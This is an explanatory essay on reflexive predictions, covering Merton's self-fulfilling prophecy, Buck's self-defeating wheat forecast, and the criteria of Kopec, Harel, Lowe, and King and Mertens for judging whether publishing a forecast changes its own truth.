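# Reflexive predictions: when a forecast can affect its own truth

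## What it means for a forecast to affect its own truth

A reflexive prediction is one that becomes more or less likely to come true because people hear it. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure, because depositors who hear it may withdraw their money. Most predictions about the physical world are not reflexive. A rain forecast leads people to carry umbrellas, but it doesn't affect whether it rains. Sociologists, economists and philosophers of science have all written about reflexive predictions, and they often use the same two invented examples.

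In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) imagined a flourishing bank in 1932. A false rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, meaning that it cannot pay what it owes, and on a Wednesday depositors queue to withdraw their money. No bank keeps enough cash on hand to repay everyone at once, so each depositor who sees the queue has a reason to join it. By the end of Thursday the bank is insolvent. Merton stipulated that it would have gone on for many years without the rumour.

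The other example, which the philosopher Roger Buck gave in 1963, runs the opposite way. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, still treats it as the classic illustration. An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. The growers hear the forecast, believe it and use their land for other things. So many do this that the glut never arrives, and the price may even rise a little. The economist need not have made any mistake, because the glut would have come if the growers had not heard the forecast.

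Anyone who looked only at the outcomes would therefore trust the rumour-monger, whose groundless claim came true, and dismiss the economist, whose well-founded claim turned out false.

### Real consequences are not enough

Merton built his account on a sentence he called the Thomas theorem: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Despite the name, nobody derived it from anything. Merton credited it to the sociologist W. I. Thomas alone, but it comes from *The Child in America*, a 1928 book that Thomas wrote with Dorothy Swaine Thomas.

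The sentence appears in their chapter on method, *The Methodology of Behavior Study*, where they defended the use of personal documents such as life histories and case records. Critics objected that people's accounts of themselves are unreliable. The Thomases replied that even a deluded account is useful, because what people do depends on how they see their situation. Their example was an inmate of Dannemora prison. He had killed several people who habitually talked to themselves in the street, because he saw their lips move and imagined that they were calling him vile names.

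The killings were real consequences of a false belief, which is all the theorem requires. But the belief stayed false, because nobody had insulted the man and the killings did not change that. The theorem is therefore weaker than self-fulfilment. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, calls it a truism that false beliefs have real consequences, and reserves the term "self-fulfilling" for beliefs whose consequences make them true.

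The wheat growers satisfy the Thomas theorem too, because they believed the glut was real and acted on that belief, and as a result there was no glut. The theorem therefore holds equally well whether people's reactions make a belief true, make it false, or don't affect its truth. If only a few growers had switched crops and the glut had arrived slightly smaller than it would otherwise have been, the forecast would have been *merely influential*. It would have changed what some people did and some details of the outcome, but not whether the prediction came true. This is easy to confuse with self-fulfilment. Showing that people reacted to a forecast is often simple, but it does little to show whether their reactions made the forecast right.

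### Merton's definition

Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that evokes "a new behavior", which in turn "makes the originally false conception come true". Each part of this definition excludes a kind of case. If Millingville's bank had been insolvent when the rumour began, the depositors would have been right. If a fire had destroyed the solvent bank the following week, their belief would not have caused its ruin. The definition also excludes the Dannemora prisoner, whose belief never came true.

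Merton thought the pattern was common. An anxious student who is sure of failing an exam worries instead of studying, and fails. Two governments become convinced that war between them is inevitable, and each answers the other's "defensive" preparations with more of its own until they are at war. Most of the essay, though, is about race in America. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. The excluded workers could get few jobs except those that employers offered during strikes, so many did become strikebreakers. As evidence that the exclusion came first, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries whose unions had since admitted Black workers.

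The rumour was about the bank's present condition, and the unionists' belief was about what a group of people was like, so neither was a forecast in the usual sense. Merton moved freely between "definitions of a situation" and "prophecies or predictions", and the difference hardly mattered for his purposes. It does matter for forecasts. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) retells the bank story with an actual prediction. An economist's theories imply that Smith's bank will soon collapse. The theories are worthless, and the bank would be fine if the economist kept quiet. But the economist publishes the prediction, customers rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank collapses.

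That economist now has a successful prediction on record. Merton warned that in such cases "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right all along. The prophet may be sincere. Merton's unionist saw Black workers crossing picket lines and believed he was going by the facts. In a way he was, but he didn't see that he had helped produce those facts.

In a footnote, Merton also named the reverse case, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that it fails to come true, but he did not pursue it there. He had already described the idea in a 1936 article on the unintended results of deliberate action. Brandmayr (2023), in *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, reports that the article's only example was Marx's prediction that wealth would grow more concentrated and the masses more miserable, which Merton thought had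 influenced the process it described. Brandmayr also notes that the predictions come from social scientists or planners in the 1936 article and from the general public in the 1948 one. Published forecasts are closer to the 1936 case, although the terms now used for these effects come from the 1948 article.

### When the belief was neither true nor false

The word "false" in Merton's definition is hard to apply to some cases. Biggs, drawing on critics from 1961 and 1971, gives the example of police who indiscriminately attack an unruly crowd because they believe it is violent, and the crowd fights back. Calling the police's initial belief false implies that the crowd was really peaceful, but it is not obvious that a crowd has any such settled character before anyone provokes it. The case is still plainly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

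Biggs instead asks what would have happened if the police had held back, rather than what the crowd was really like. If the crowd would have gone home quietly, the officers' belief produced the violence, whatever the crowd was like beforehand. Biggs therefore refers to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary". A belief is arbitrary if it had no better claim to be true than its rivals, because a different belief would have created a different reality.

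Merton's definition needs this correction even more for forecasts than for beliefs about the present. An auditor can check on Monday whether a bank is solvent, but nobody can check then whether it will fail by Friday, so there is no initial falsehood to find in the way the definition suggests. The initial falsehood is replaced by the *baseline*, which is what would have happened, or how likely the predicted event would have been, if the forecaster had not made the forecast known. In Kopec's story the baseline is a bank that carries on as usual, and in Buck's it is a glut.

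### Whether anyone has to be fooled

Biggs adds a requirement that Merton left implicit, which is that the people involved must be mistaken about what caused what. Suppose a teacher believes that a pupil has great ability and so gives that pupil better or warmer teaching, and the pupil comes to do well. The improvement has to be real, since a teacher who merely sees brilliance in ordinary work is showing confirmation bias. Teacher and pupil must also both suppose that the ability was there from the beginning and explains both the teacher's opinion and the pupil's marks, when in fact the opinion led to the marks. Their mistake is understandable, since teachers very often think highly of a pupil because the pupil is good.

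This requirement separates self-fulfilling prophecies from conventions. British drivers keep to the left because each expects the others to, and by doing so they make the expectation correct. Biggs does not count this as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because none of the drivers thinks the left is naturally the proper side, and they switch easily to the right in France.

The requirement is sensible for explaining how a social error survives for decades, since the unionist's misreading is what keeps the exclusion going, but it is too strict as a condition on forecasts. A depositor who hears a forecast of collapse and is sure that the bank is sound still has good reason to get there early if he expects other people to panic. If everyone in the queue reasoned this way, knowing that the withdrawals were causing the collapse, the bank would still fail. The forecast would have made itself true without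 anyone misunderstanding how. The wheat growers could likewise fully understand that their own switching was eliminating the glut.

Forecasters sometimes say openly that they expect a forecast to help make itself true. In his 1971 budget message, President Nixon wrote that he was counting on his optimistic economic forecast to become "a self-fulfilling prophecy". Brandmayr quotes Merton's response, decades later, that other conditions aside, this happens "only when the prophet has acquired widespread credibility". Merton's objection was that Nixon lacked this credibility, not that an openly declared attempt could not count. For social theories, Biggs also relaxes the requirement that people be unaware of their own effect, allowing that those who try to bring about the revolution Marx predicted may partly know that they are making it happen.

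### A working vocabulary

Kopec treats a *prediction* as a claim that a stated event will happen, regardless of who makes it or how they word it. People can express the same prediction in very different ways. For example, a school that puts a new pupil in the reading group for weak readers has expressed the prediction that the pupil will read poorly, at least to anyone who knows what the group is for. *Dissemination* is how a prediction becomes known, including to whom and through what channel. The distinction matters because a prediction that a bank will fail has no effect on the bank while it stays in a notebook, but may have a large effect if the evening news reports it.

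A *probability forecast* gives a probability that an event will happen, such as 30%. A person's *credence* is how strongly they believe a claim, expressed as a probability. Even a low credence can affect what someone does. A depositor with only a 5% credence that their bank will fail might still queue for an hour to withdraw their money.

A *reflexive prediction* is one whose dissemination changes its truth or its chance of being true. Kopec added the part about chance. Earlier philosophers had asked whether dissemination was enough to make a false prediction true or a true one false. Kopec objected that hardly any prediction in the social sciences would meet that test, because luck nearly always affects the result. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this year, and a published prediction of failure raises the chance to 30%. The prediction is *self-fulfilling* because dissemination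 has made it more likely to be true, even though the bank will probably survive. A *self-defeating* prediction, which older texts call "suicidal" or "self-frustrating", is one that dissemination makes false or less likely to be true. It can still come true if too few people react.

Suppose an economist publishes a forecast that wheat will sell for $4 a bushel, and growers respond by planting less, so the price turns out to be $6. If the economist had published $6 instead, growers would have planted more and the price would have been $4.50. A *reaction function* gives the actual outcome for each forecast that the economist might publish. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani described an apparent regress in which the forecaster corrects for the audience's reaction, the audience reacts to the correction, and so on without end. This regress had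 led people to suspect that correct public prediction might be impossible in the social sciences. But there may be a price in between, say $5, that would lead growers to plant just enough wheat to produce that price. A forecast that is still accurate after people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

A *responsive agent* is someone or something that changes its behaviour because of a forecast's content. Harel gives an example in which people respond to a forecast but not to its content. A scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period, and the number would otherwise have been too high. Editors run stories about the prediction because the scientist is well known, though they neither believe nor disbelieve it, and their stories bring the total up to the predicted figure. The prediction came true because it was disseminated, so it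 is reflexive in the broad sense above. Harel would exclude it because nobody acted on a belief in what the scientist had predicted. Such cases are unusual, and it matters little what we call them. Cases of practical importance nearly always involve a responsive agent, which on Harel's account could in principle be an advanced AI system as well as a person.

Researchers often measure these effects by comparing two groups, such as pupils a teacher has been led to expect a lot from and classmates the teacher has been told nothing about. They report the result as a *standardized mean difference*, which is the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, so that they can compare results from different tests.

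### Hearing, believing and acting

Buck's definition of a reflexive prediction, as Harel describes it, has four conditions. First, the prediction's truth would have been different if it had been disseminated differently. Second, the people involved would not have held the beliefs they acted on without that dissemination. Third, they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so had they heard it. Fourth, something about the dissemination or its effects was abnormal, or at least unexpected by somebody. This last condition seems unnecessary. If a ministry issued a glut forecast every spring to steer planting, and everyone knew this, the forecast would still change the harvest.

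The rest of the definition comes down to three questions about any forecast.

Whether a forecast affects its own truth depends on who hears it. The rumour about Millingville's bank had to reach the bank's depositors, and a wheat forecast doesn't affect the crop if it appears in a journal that no wheat grower sees.

Whether a forecast affects its own truth depends partly on who believes it. A known crank could have predicted the bank's ruin every week without harm. The depositor who trusts the bank but not the other depositors complicates this, because that person acted on a belief about what others would believe.

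The whole town might have heard the rumour and believed it, but only depositors could start a run. *Outcome dependence* is how much a forecast's outcome depends on the actions of people who may hear the forecast. It is high for forecasts about a bank that relies on its depositors' confidence, close to zero for forecasts of tomorrow's rain, and somewhere in between for a great many others.

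## Comparing the outcome with and without the forecast

Judging whether a forecast affected its own truth starts with choosing a baseline. The forecaster might have said nothing, published a different number or told fewer people, and the verdict can depend on which alternative is the baseline.

Suppose a ratings agency publishes a 30% chance that a bank will fail this year, and nervous depositors react, bringing the real chance to 20%. If the agency had said nothing, the chance would have been 5%, so publishing the forecast made failure more likely. But perhaps the agency was choosing between 30% and 60%, and publishing 60% would have caused a bigger run and a 50% chance of failure. Compared with publishing 60%, publishing 30% made failure less likely. Or perhaps a few companies hold most of the bank's deposits, and the agency could have sent them the 30% figure privately. If those companies'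 withdrawals account for the whole effect, the chance would have been 20% either way, and telling the public made no difference.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to publish needs the first, and someone deciding what number to publish or whom to tell needs one of the others. The usual baseline is publishing nothing, but that can itself affect the outcome. If the agency publishes figures for every bank each quarter and leaves one out, depositors may take the omission as bad news, and the baseline then has to include their reaction.

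The choice of comparison also affects the apparent size of the effect. Biggs compares one belief with a different belief, rather than with no belief. Suppose a pupil would score 70 with a teacher who has high expectations, 60 with a teacher who has no opinion and 50 with a teacher who has low expectations. Biggs's comparison gives an effect of 20 marks, which combines the benefit of high expectations with the harm of low ones. Comparing high expectations with no opinion gives an effect of 10 marks.

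### Romanos, Vetterling and Kopec

Later writers started from a criterion that the philosopher George Romanos proposed in a 1973 article. He called a prediction reflexive if its "formulation/dissemination style" was a causal factor in whether it came true. Harel gives the example of a forecast of rain in New York, written in English and printed in *The New York Times*. The forecast would be reflexive only if its formulation (in English) or its dissemination (in that newspaper) helped to determine whether it rained.

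Vetterling (1976), in *More on Reflexive Predictions*, kept the causal test but removed the prediction's formulation from it, leaving only its "dissemination status". Kopec also leaves out the formulation, because he regards a prediction as the same claim whatever its wording. This changes the test little, since the choice of words can count as part of the dissemination. A front-page headline and a table in an annual report may express the same prediction and have very different effects.

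"Causal factor" is vague, and Kopec found a more exact version in Romanos's discussion of how scientists test theories. On that version, a prediction is self-fulfilling if some well-accepted theory implies that publishing the prediction was sufficient, in the conditions of the time, to bring about the predicted event. Kopec thought the reference to an accepted theory was a mistake. A forecast of a bank run could cause one in a country where nobody had any theory of bank runs. Having a theory would only help people recognise that the forecast had made itself true.

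Kopec's more serious objection was to the word "sufficient". Suppose a bank is already insolvent and will close on Friday whatever anyone says. On Wednesday an economist predicts that it will close within the week, and the resulting run is large enough to close it on Thursday. Dissemination of the prediction was sufficient for the closure, but the prediction would have come true anyway. Kopec called this problem causal overdetermination, meaning that the event had another cause that would have been enough without the forecast. He therefore required dissemination to be sufficient to change the prediction's truth value from what it would have been without dissemination. He called predictions that meet this condition *strongly reflexive*.

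Overdetermination can also occur when there is more than one forecaster. Suppose two newspapers predict a sound bank's failure on the same morning, and either report alone would have caused the run. If one newspaper had kept quiet, the bank would still have failed, so neither report changed the prediction from false to true. The baseline should therefore be silence from both newspapers, which shows their joint effect because the bank would then have survived. The same approach applies when many people publish similar forecasts at about the same time, since their combined effect can be large even if removing any one forecast would change almost nothing.

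### An election decided by coin tosses

Kopec thought even the strong criterion was too narrow, and he showed why with an imaginary American presidential election. Among people who have decided how to vote, Smith leads Jones by nine votes. Another ten voters are undecided, and each plans to toss a coin, voting for Smith on heads or Jones on tails. A respected analyst has concluded that Jones will win and is considering whether to announce this on television.

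If the analyst says nothing, Jones can win only if all ten coins land tails, which would turn a nine-vote deficit into a one-vote lead. If exactly one coin lands heads, Jones gains nine votes and Smith gains one, so Smith wins by one vote. The chance of ten tails is 1 in 1,024, so Smith's chance of winning is just over 99.9%.

If the analyst makes the announcement, 18 people who had not planned to vote join the bandwagon and vote for Jones. Nobody else reacts, and the undecided voters still toss their coins. Jones now leads by nine votes, and Smith can win only if all ten coins land heads. The announcement raises Jones's chance of winning from just under 0.1% to just over 99.9%.

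This forecast is not strongly reflexive, because the broadcast is not *sufficient* to change the winner, although it almost always does. Suppose that each coin would land the same way with or without the broadcast. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of heads and tails, and in 1,022 of them the broadcast turns a Smith victory into a Jones victory. But if all ten coins land tails, Jones wins either way, and if all ten land heads, Smith wins either way.

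Kopec's solution was the weak criterion, on which a prediction is *weakly reflexive* if disseminating it changes the probability of the predicted event. The name is slightly misleading, because "weakly" refers to how little the criterion requires rather than to the size of the effect. A weakly reflexive prediction can have an enormous effect, as in the election, or a negligible one, such as raising Jones's chance from 40% to 40.01%. The label is therefore of little use unless we also know how far the probability moved.

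### Outcomes that move towards a forecast without reaching it

For some forecasts, even the change in probability is a poor measure. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe, 2018) discusses experiments that Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames reported in 1981. They gave people resources to keep or contribute to a public good, which benefits everyone in a group whether or not they helped pay for it. A strict version of the economic theory of free riding predicts that people will contribute nothing. Participants usually contributed 40% to 60% of their resources, but economics graduate students contributed only about 20%.

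Social scientists disagree about whether economics students behave more selfishly because they have learned theories that predict selfishness or because selfish people are more likely to study economics. Lowe imagines a simpler experiment to separate the question of definition from this dispute. The researchers tell only some participants that contributions will be zero. Those participants contribute 20%, while the others contribute about 50%, and the forecast is the only plausible reason for the difference.

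The forecast of zero is still false, so it isn't strongly reflexive. It is hardly even weakly reflexive, because the chance of everyone contributing exactly nothing was tiny both before and after the announcement. But the people who heard the forecast came much closer to contributing nothing. Lowe therefore suggests judging such cases by how closely the outcome matches the forecast. Among the participants who heard it, the gap between the two shrank from about 50 percentage points to 20.

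This measure is better for most forecasts of quantities. If an economist predicts that wheat will sell for $4 a bushel and publication brings the price down from $5 to $4.10, it would make little sense to focus on the chance that the price is exactly $4. The outcome of a yes-or-no event, such as whether a candidate wins, can't move closer to the forecast in this way, and Kopec's measure works well for such events.

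### Probability forecasts

A probability forecast is about a yes-or-no event, but the published number can be closer to or further from the event's real chance. Kopec left such forecasts for later work, but noted that announcing a 90% chance of victory might move the real chance towards 90% or away from it.

A working extension of his test, which Kopec did not propose himself, is to ask whether publication made the event more or less likely and, separately, whether it brought the real chance closer to the published number. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast. An analyst publishes a figure of 30%, which is 10 points too high. Depositors react, and the chance of failure rises to 70%. Publication has made failure more likely and the forecast less accurate, because the published figure is now 40 points too low.

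Other reactions to the same forecast would give other combinations:

| Chance of failure after publication | Effect on the event | Gap between the forecast and the real chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Less likely | Grows from 10 to 20 points |
| 30% | More likely | Shrinks from 10 points to zero |
| 40% | More likely | Stays at 10 points |
| 70% | More likely | Grows from 10 to 40 points |

A forecast can also become more accurate by making an event less likely. If the baseline chance had been 50%, and publishing a forecast of 30% had reassured depositors enough to reduce it to 35%, the gap between the forecast and the actual chance would have shrunk from 20 points to 5. Calling a probability forecast "self-fulfilling" is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean that the event became more likely or that the forecast became more accurate.

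Kopec expected that any treatment of these forecasts would need a scoring rule, a formula for grading probability forecasts against what happened. His example was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. When the real chance is 20%, a forecast of 30% has an average score of 0.17. If publication raises the real chance to 30%, the forecast becomes exactly right, but its average score worsens to 0.21.

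This happens because the average score is the sum of two parts, (*p* − *q*)² and *q*(1 − *q*), where *p* is the forecast and *q* is the real chance. The first part depends on how far the forecast is from the real chance, and in this example it falls from 0.01 to zero. The second depends on how unpredictable the event is, and it rises from 0.16 to 0.21 because an event with a 30% chance is harder to predict than one with a 20% chance. Only the first part shows whether publication made the forecast more accurate. Nobody can observe the real chance directly, so separating the parts in practice takes many similar forecasts or a good model of the event.

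### Merely influential forecasts

A merely influential forecast can still have large effects. Suppose researchers predict that a vaccine will be available by 2030. Without the prediction, the vaccine would have arrived in 2028, but the publicity attracts funding and it arrives in 2027. The extra year may matter a great deal to patients, but the prediction is merely influential because it would have been true either way.

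If publicity had instead brought the vaccine forward from 2031 to 2029, the prediction would have been self-fulfilling. If publicity had led rival teams to give up and so delayed the vaccine from 2029 to 2031, the prediction would have been self-defeating. Any prediction that affects people or events by becoming known falls into one of these three classes.

A prediction's class depends on exactly what the forecaster predicted. Suppose publicity still moves the vaccine's arrival from 2028 to 2027, but the researchers had predicted that it would arrive *in* 2028. Their prediction would have defeated itself, whereas a prediction of 2027 would have fulfilled itself.

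Predictive policing is a less obvious example. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes computer systems that predict which areas will have the most crime. Police send extra patrols to those areas and record offences they would otherwise have missed. The patrols can therefore make a prediction of a high *recorded* crime rate come true, even if people there commit no more crimes than before. In that case, the patrols would not affect whether a prediction about the number of crimes committed is true.

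Writers draw these boundaries differently. King and Mertens call a prediction reflexive if it affects the predicted outcome, which could include the vaccine prediction. Lowe quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, whose term "the Oedipus effect" is broader still and covers the influence of any item of information on the situation it refers to. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a distinction closer to the one here. He calls a piece of economics "effective" if using it changes the economy, but "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, only if using it makes the economy more like the economists' description.

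Far fewer predictions count as merely influential under Kopec's weak criterion. The vaccine example assumes that the arrival dates were certain. In reality, there might be an 80% chance of having the vaccine by 2030 without the prediction and a 90% chance with it, since anything that speeds up the work will usually improve the chance of meeting the deadline. Because the prediction raises that chance, it is self-fulfilling on the weak criterion, even if the vaccine would have arrived in time anyway.

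A prediction is merely influential if it has effects but leaves the probability of the predicted outcome unchanged. For example, publicity might affect which of two equally capable companies makes the vaccine. The category can also reasonably include predictions that barely change the probability, say from 99% to 99.1%. There is no natural cut-off, and people who care about the outcome for different reasons may want to use different ones.

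### Harel's before-and-after test

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast, which is an obvious weakness of comparisons with a baseline. Harel would avoid them for this reason, because a definition is of limited use to scientists if they can never verify that a case meets it. Harel instead proposes comparing predictions that a theory made at different times.

In 1963, Buck rejected comparisons over time, arguing that a prediction about a particular event cannot be true at one time and false at another. Harel replies that a *theory* can produce a true prediction at one time and a false one at another. For example, if a theory implies that it will rain on both Sunday and Monday, and it rains only on Sunday, the theory has produced one true prediction and one false one.

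On Harel's definition, a theory is self-defeating in relation to two of its predictions and a group of people if four conditions hold:

1. The earlier prediction was true, and the later prediction about the same variable was false.
2. The people believed the later prediction.
3. Their belief explains how they reacted.
4. Their reaction was causally sufficient to make the later prediction false.

In Harel's version of the wheat example, the economist first tests the theory privately and finds that its predictions are correct. They fail only after the economist publishes the theory and growers act on it. For a self-fulfilling theory, the predictions would be wrong in the private test and become correct after people act on the published theory.

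If the economist's private predictions had been just as inaccurate, it would be hard to blame the growers for the published one's failure. But a theory's record can also change for reasons unrelated to publication. Suppose there is a drought in the year the economist publishes. The price might have been higher than predicted even if no grower had heard the forecast. To find out how much of the rise was due to the growers' reaction, we need the baseline, which is the price there would have been without that reaction.

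Harel's fourth condition addresses this by requiring that the growers' reaction was sufficient to prevent the glut. But that is a causal claim, which comparing two predictions with two prices cannot establish. The condition also brings back the problem Kopec found in Romanos's account. Suppose the growers cut their planting enough to prevent the glut, but the drought would have prevented it anyway. All four conditions hold, so the theory counts as self-defeating, even though its prediction would have failed if the economist had kept it private.

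The test can also miss real effects. Suppose the theory was accurate last year and a new subsidy would have made it fail this year, but the growers' reaction to the published forecast happens to cancel out the subsidy's effect. The forecast comes true only because the economist published it, but Harel's first condition rules the case out because the theory's earlier and later predictions were both true.

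Many forecasts have no earlier counterpart. If an analyst predicts that a particular bank will fail for the first time, there is no previous failure of that bank to compare. One of Harel's examples has the same difficulty. A physicist calculates that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the forecast and invents something that can. The physicist's theory may have a long record of predicting how asteroids move, but there is no earlier forecast of this collision to compare. We can still be confident that the forecast defeated itself, because we can reliably calculate where the asteroid would have gone if nobody had interfered.

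Harel's real example shows how a comparison over time can mislead. Several decades ago, many scientists thought the snow leopard would probably soon become extinct. Governments and conservation organisations responded. In 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which assesses how threatened species are, changed the snow leopard's status from Endangered to Vulnerable. Harel calls this a clear case of a self-defeating prediction and says conservation had stabilised the population.

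But the change of status did not reflect a measurable improvement, according to the Snow Leopard Trust's *Frequently Asked Questions on Snow Leopard's Red List Status*. The IUCN had revised its estimate of the number of adult snow leopards and corrected a mistake in its 2008 assessment, and it described the change as "non-genuine". Mongabay's *Snow leopards no longer endangered but still in decline* (2017) quotes the IUCN's statement that numbers were still falling.

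Conservation may still have helped. Atlas Obscura's *Snow Leopards Are Finally No Longer Listed as Endangered* reports that the IUCN expected the population to fall by at least 10% over about 23 years. That decline was much slower than the IUCN had previously estimated, and it credited conservation programmes with the difference. To test that explanation, we would need to estimate how many snow leopards there would have been without the programmes. To attribute the difference to the scientists' warnings, we would also need to know how much of the conservation work would have happened without those warnings.

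Researchers can sometimes make such estimates by experiment. Biggs describes a medical method in which all the patients receive the same painkiller through a drip, but only some of them know they have received it. Because the drug is the same, the difference in average pain between the groups shows the effect of knowing about the treatment. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* randomly varies automated predictions to find out whether a system is causing the behaviour it predicts. The paper includes a pilot study on a system already in use in a search engine.

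These experiments give average effects, so they don't show what would have happened to a particular patient. Nobody can run the same national election both with and without a forecast. For a single event, the baseline has to come from similar cases, from a model of how people would have behaved, or from the same theory's record before anyone published it. Harel's comparison uses this last kind of evidence.

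## Checking who hears the forecast and who believes it

Forecasts usually affect their own truth through the people who hear them, so the next step after choosing a baseline is to find out who heard the forecast and whether they believed it. The last three of Buck's four conditions, which Harel quotes, concern the audience. They require that people held the relevant beliefs only because the prediction was public (or private), that they believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have, and that something about this was abnormal or unexpected.

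The condition about where people's beliefs came from separates forecasts that change people's minds from forecasts that match what they already believe. Suppose wheat growers see that every field in the district is full and decide to plant something else. An economist then forecasts a glut. The growers hear the forecast, believe it and switch crops, but they would have switched anyway. A survey finding that 90% of growers believed the forecast would therefore be little evidence that it affected them. We would need to know how many of them expected a glut only because of the forecast.

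### Forecasts that nobody published

An unpublished forecast can count as reflexive under Buck's definition because he included people who *would have* believed a prediction. Suppose the economist writes the glut forecast in a notebook and tells nobody. The growers plant as usual, the glut arrives, and the forecast is correct. If the economist had published it, the growers would have believed it and planted less, and it would have been wrong. The growers' belief that this was an ordinary year depended on the forecast staying private. If economists normally publish such forecasts, keeping this one secret was also abnormal, so the forecast meets all of Buck's conditions.

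The notebook forecast had no effect on anything, so it is odd to call it reflexive. Under the definition used here, it is only potentially reflexive. But Buck's broader usage is useful in practice, because a forecaster's predictions may all be correct while they are private and start to be wrong once they are public. Anyone deciding whether to publish needs to consider this.

The audience for a forecast also includes everyone who can derive it, even if nobody has announced it. Harel distinguishes a theory, a general claim, from the specific predictions that follow from it. Suppose an economist publishes a formula that gives the autumn price of wheat from the area planted and the spring rainfall, and the government publishes both figures. Any grower can then work out the predicted price. Biggs points out that anyone who believes an economic theory's predictions about prices has a reason to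 trade on them.

The audience can also be the forecaster alone. A teacher may privately conclude that a pupil will do well and give that pupil harder work without telling anyone why. King and Mertens agree with Romanos that a prediction can affect its own truth without being announced. On their account, someone or something only has to use it. For example, a computer system might predict that a shopper will like a product and automatically display an advertisement for it, without any person learning of the prediction.

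### Whether the effect has to be a surprise

Adolf Grünbaum called Buck's condition about abnormality perceptive and sound in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963). He agreed that people who call a prediction reflexive are tacitly comparing normal conditions with disturbed ones.

A railway timetable shows why someone might want this condition. According to the timetable, a train will leave at 9:05. Staff and passengers believe this and act on it, and the train would probably not leave at exactly 9:05 if nobody had seen the timetable. Yet it would be strange to call the timetable a self-fulfilling prophecy. One reason, under Buck's condition, is that timetables are normally published and the effects of publishing them surprise nobody.

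But a statement can sound strange when it is both true and obvious, and everyone already knows that the timetable helps make itself true. Buck's condition also has the awkward consequence that one listener's surprise can make a forecast reflexive, because an effect meets the condition if it is unexpected to the forecaster, to whoever calls the prediction reflexive, or to that person's listeners. Suppose two economists are discussing a glut forecast that growers react to every year, and neither finds the reaction abnormal or unexpected. On Buck's definition, the forecast isn't reflexive. If a student joins them and is surprised by the growers' reaction, the forecast becomes reflexive, even though the growers' behavior hasn't changed.

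It still matters whether the forecaster expected the audience to react, since a forecaster who expected it could have allowed for it. King and Mertens discuss this kind of surprise using the term "process mistake", which means treating something as beyond the influence of one's own work when it is not. For example, a teacher might assume that a pupil's progress is fixed by ability. King and Mertens think such mistakes explain much of what goes wrong with self-fulfilling prophecies, but they leave them out of the definition and criticise Biggs for including them.

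### Public forecasts that people ignore

A forecast can be widely heard without being believed. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, observes that icebergs do not respond to a captain's warning and that the market rarely responds to a single investment manager. Unlike the iceberg, investors can hear the forecast, but most have no reason to care what one manager thinks. They do react to well-known forecasters who have been right before, especially those who invest their own money in line with their predictions.

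King and Mertens use the word "credentials" for whatever leads someone to treat a prediction as fit to rely on. They list seven kinds:

| Credential | Why someone relies on the prediction |
|---|---|
| Persuasion | The prediction, or its presentation, is convincing |
| Deference | The situation requires people to defer to the forecaster |
| Reputation | The forecaster seems to be an expert |
| Wishful thinking | The prediction is welcome |
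| Herd instinct | Other people are relying on it |
| Availability | Any prediction would help, and this is the one to hand |
| Process design | The procedure requires a prediction of this kind |

Most of the reasons people rely on a forecast have little to do with evidence. A police captain may send patrols to the areas a computer system has picked out simply because the department bought the system for that purpose. A poor forecast that fits an organisation's routine may have more effect than a good one in an unfamiliar form, so the quality of a forecast is not enough to estimate how many people will rely on it.

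Scientific forecasts also benefit from the authority of science. In *Self-Fulfilling Science* (2021), Lowe argues that many people now give science the kind of authority over the future that people once gave to oracles, and that scientific theories therefore shape what people believe and do. Lowe acknowledges that this authority is not absolute. It makes a forecast more believable only to people who accept it.

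People may not believe what they are told, even in a laboratory. Biggs describes a 1993 experiment on the effects of caffeine in which the researchers gave some participants a placebo and told them so. A third of these participants believed they had received caffeine. Biggs suggests that participants in experiments expect researchers to deceive them.

Publicity can make a forecast less credible. In 1968, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment in which they told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had chosen at random, were about to make unusual progress. The press reported the findings widely. Biggs thinks that teachers in later versions of the experiment may well have become suspicious when psychologists arrived with a list of exceptionally talented pupils. If so, those studies underestimated the effect of teachers' expectations, because some of the teachers never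 formed them.

### Responding to a forecast without believing it

Harel counts a prediction as reflexive only if people believe it and react because of that belief. Harel's case of the newspaper editors, who covered a scientist's prediction about newspaper coverage without considering whether it was true, is meant to show what goes wrong without this requirement. In a second case, publishing the prediction is enough to make it true. A scholar of scientific publishing predicts how many articles will appear in the field's open journals, which publish work without editing or peer review. The number would have been one lower than predicted, but the scholar publishes the prediction in one of these journals, and that article makes up the difference.

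The prediction came true because it was published, even if nobody ever read it. In another version, the prediction would have been exactly right, but the scholar's own article raises the total by one and makes it wrong. Harel hopes such cases will persuade even defenders of Romanos's definition that it is too broad.

One way to pick out such cases is to imagine the same publication with different content. If the scholar had predicted another number, or written about something else, the article would still have added one to the total. The editors would still have run their stories if the scientist had predicted a different figure. But if the wheat economist had forecast a shortage instead of a glut, the growers would have planted more wheat rather than less, so they were responding to the forecast's content.

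Harel quotes a 2021 definition by Lowe that includes this distinction. Lowe defines a scientific claim as self-fulfilling to the degree that "content-responsive actions" bring the world closer to what the claim describes. The definition excludes the editors and the journal article, as Harel wants, but it doesn't mention belief.

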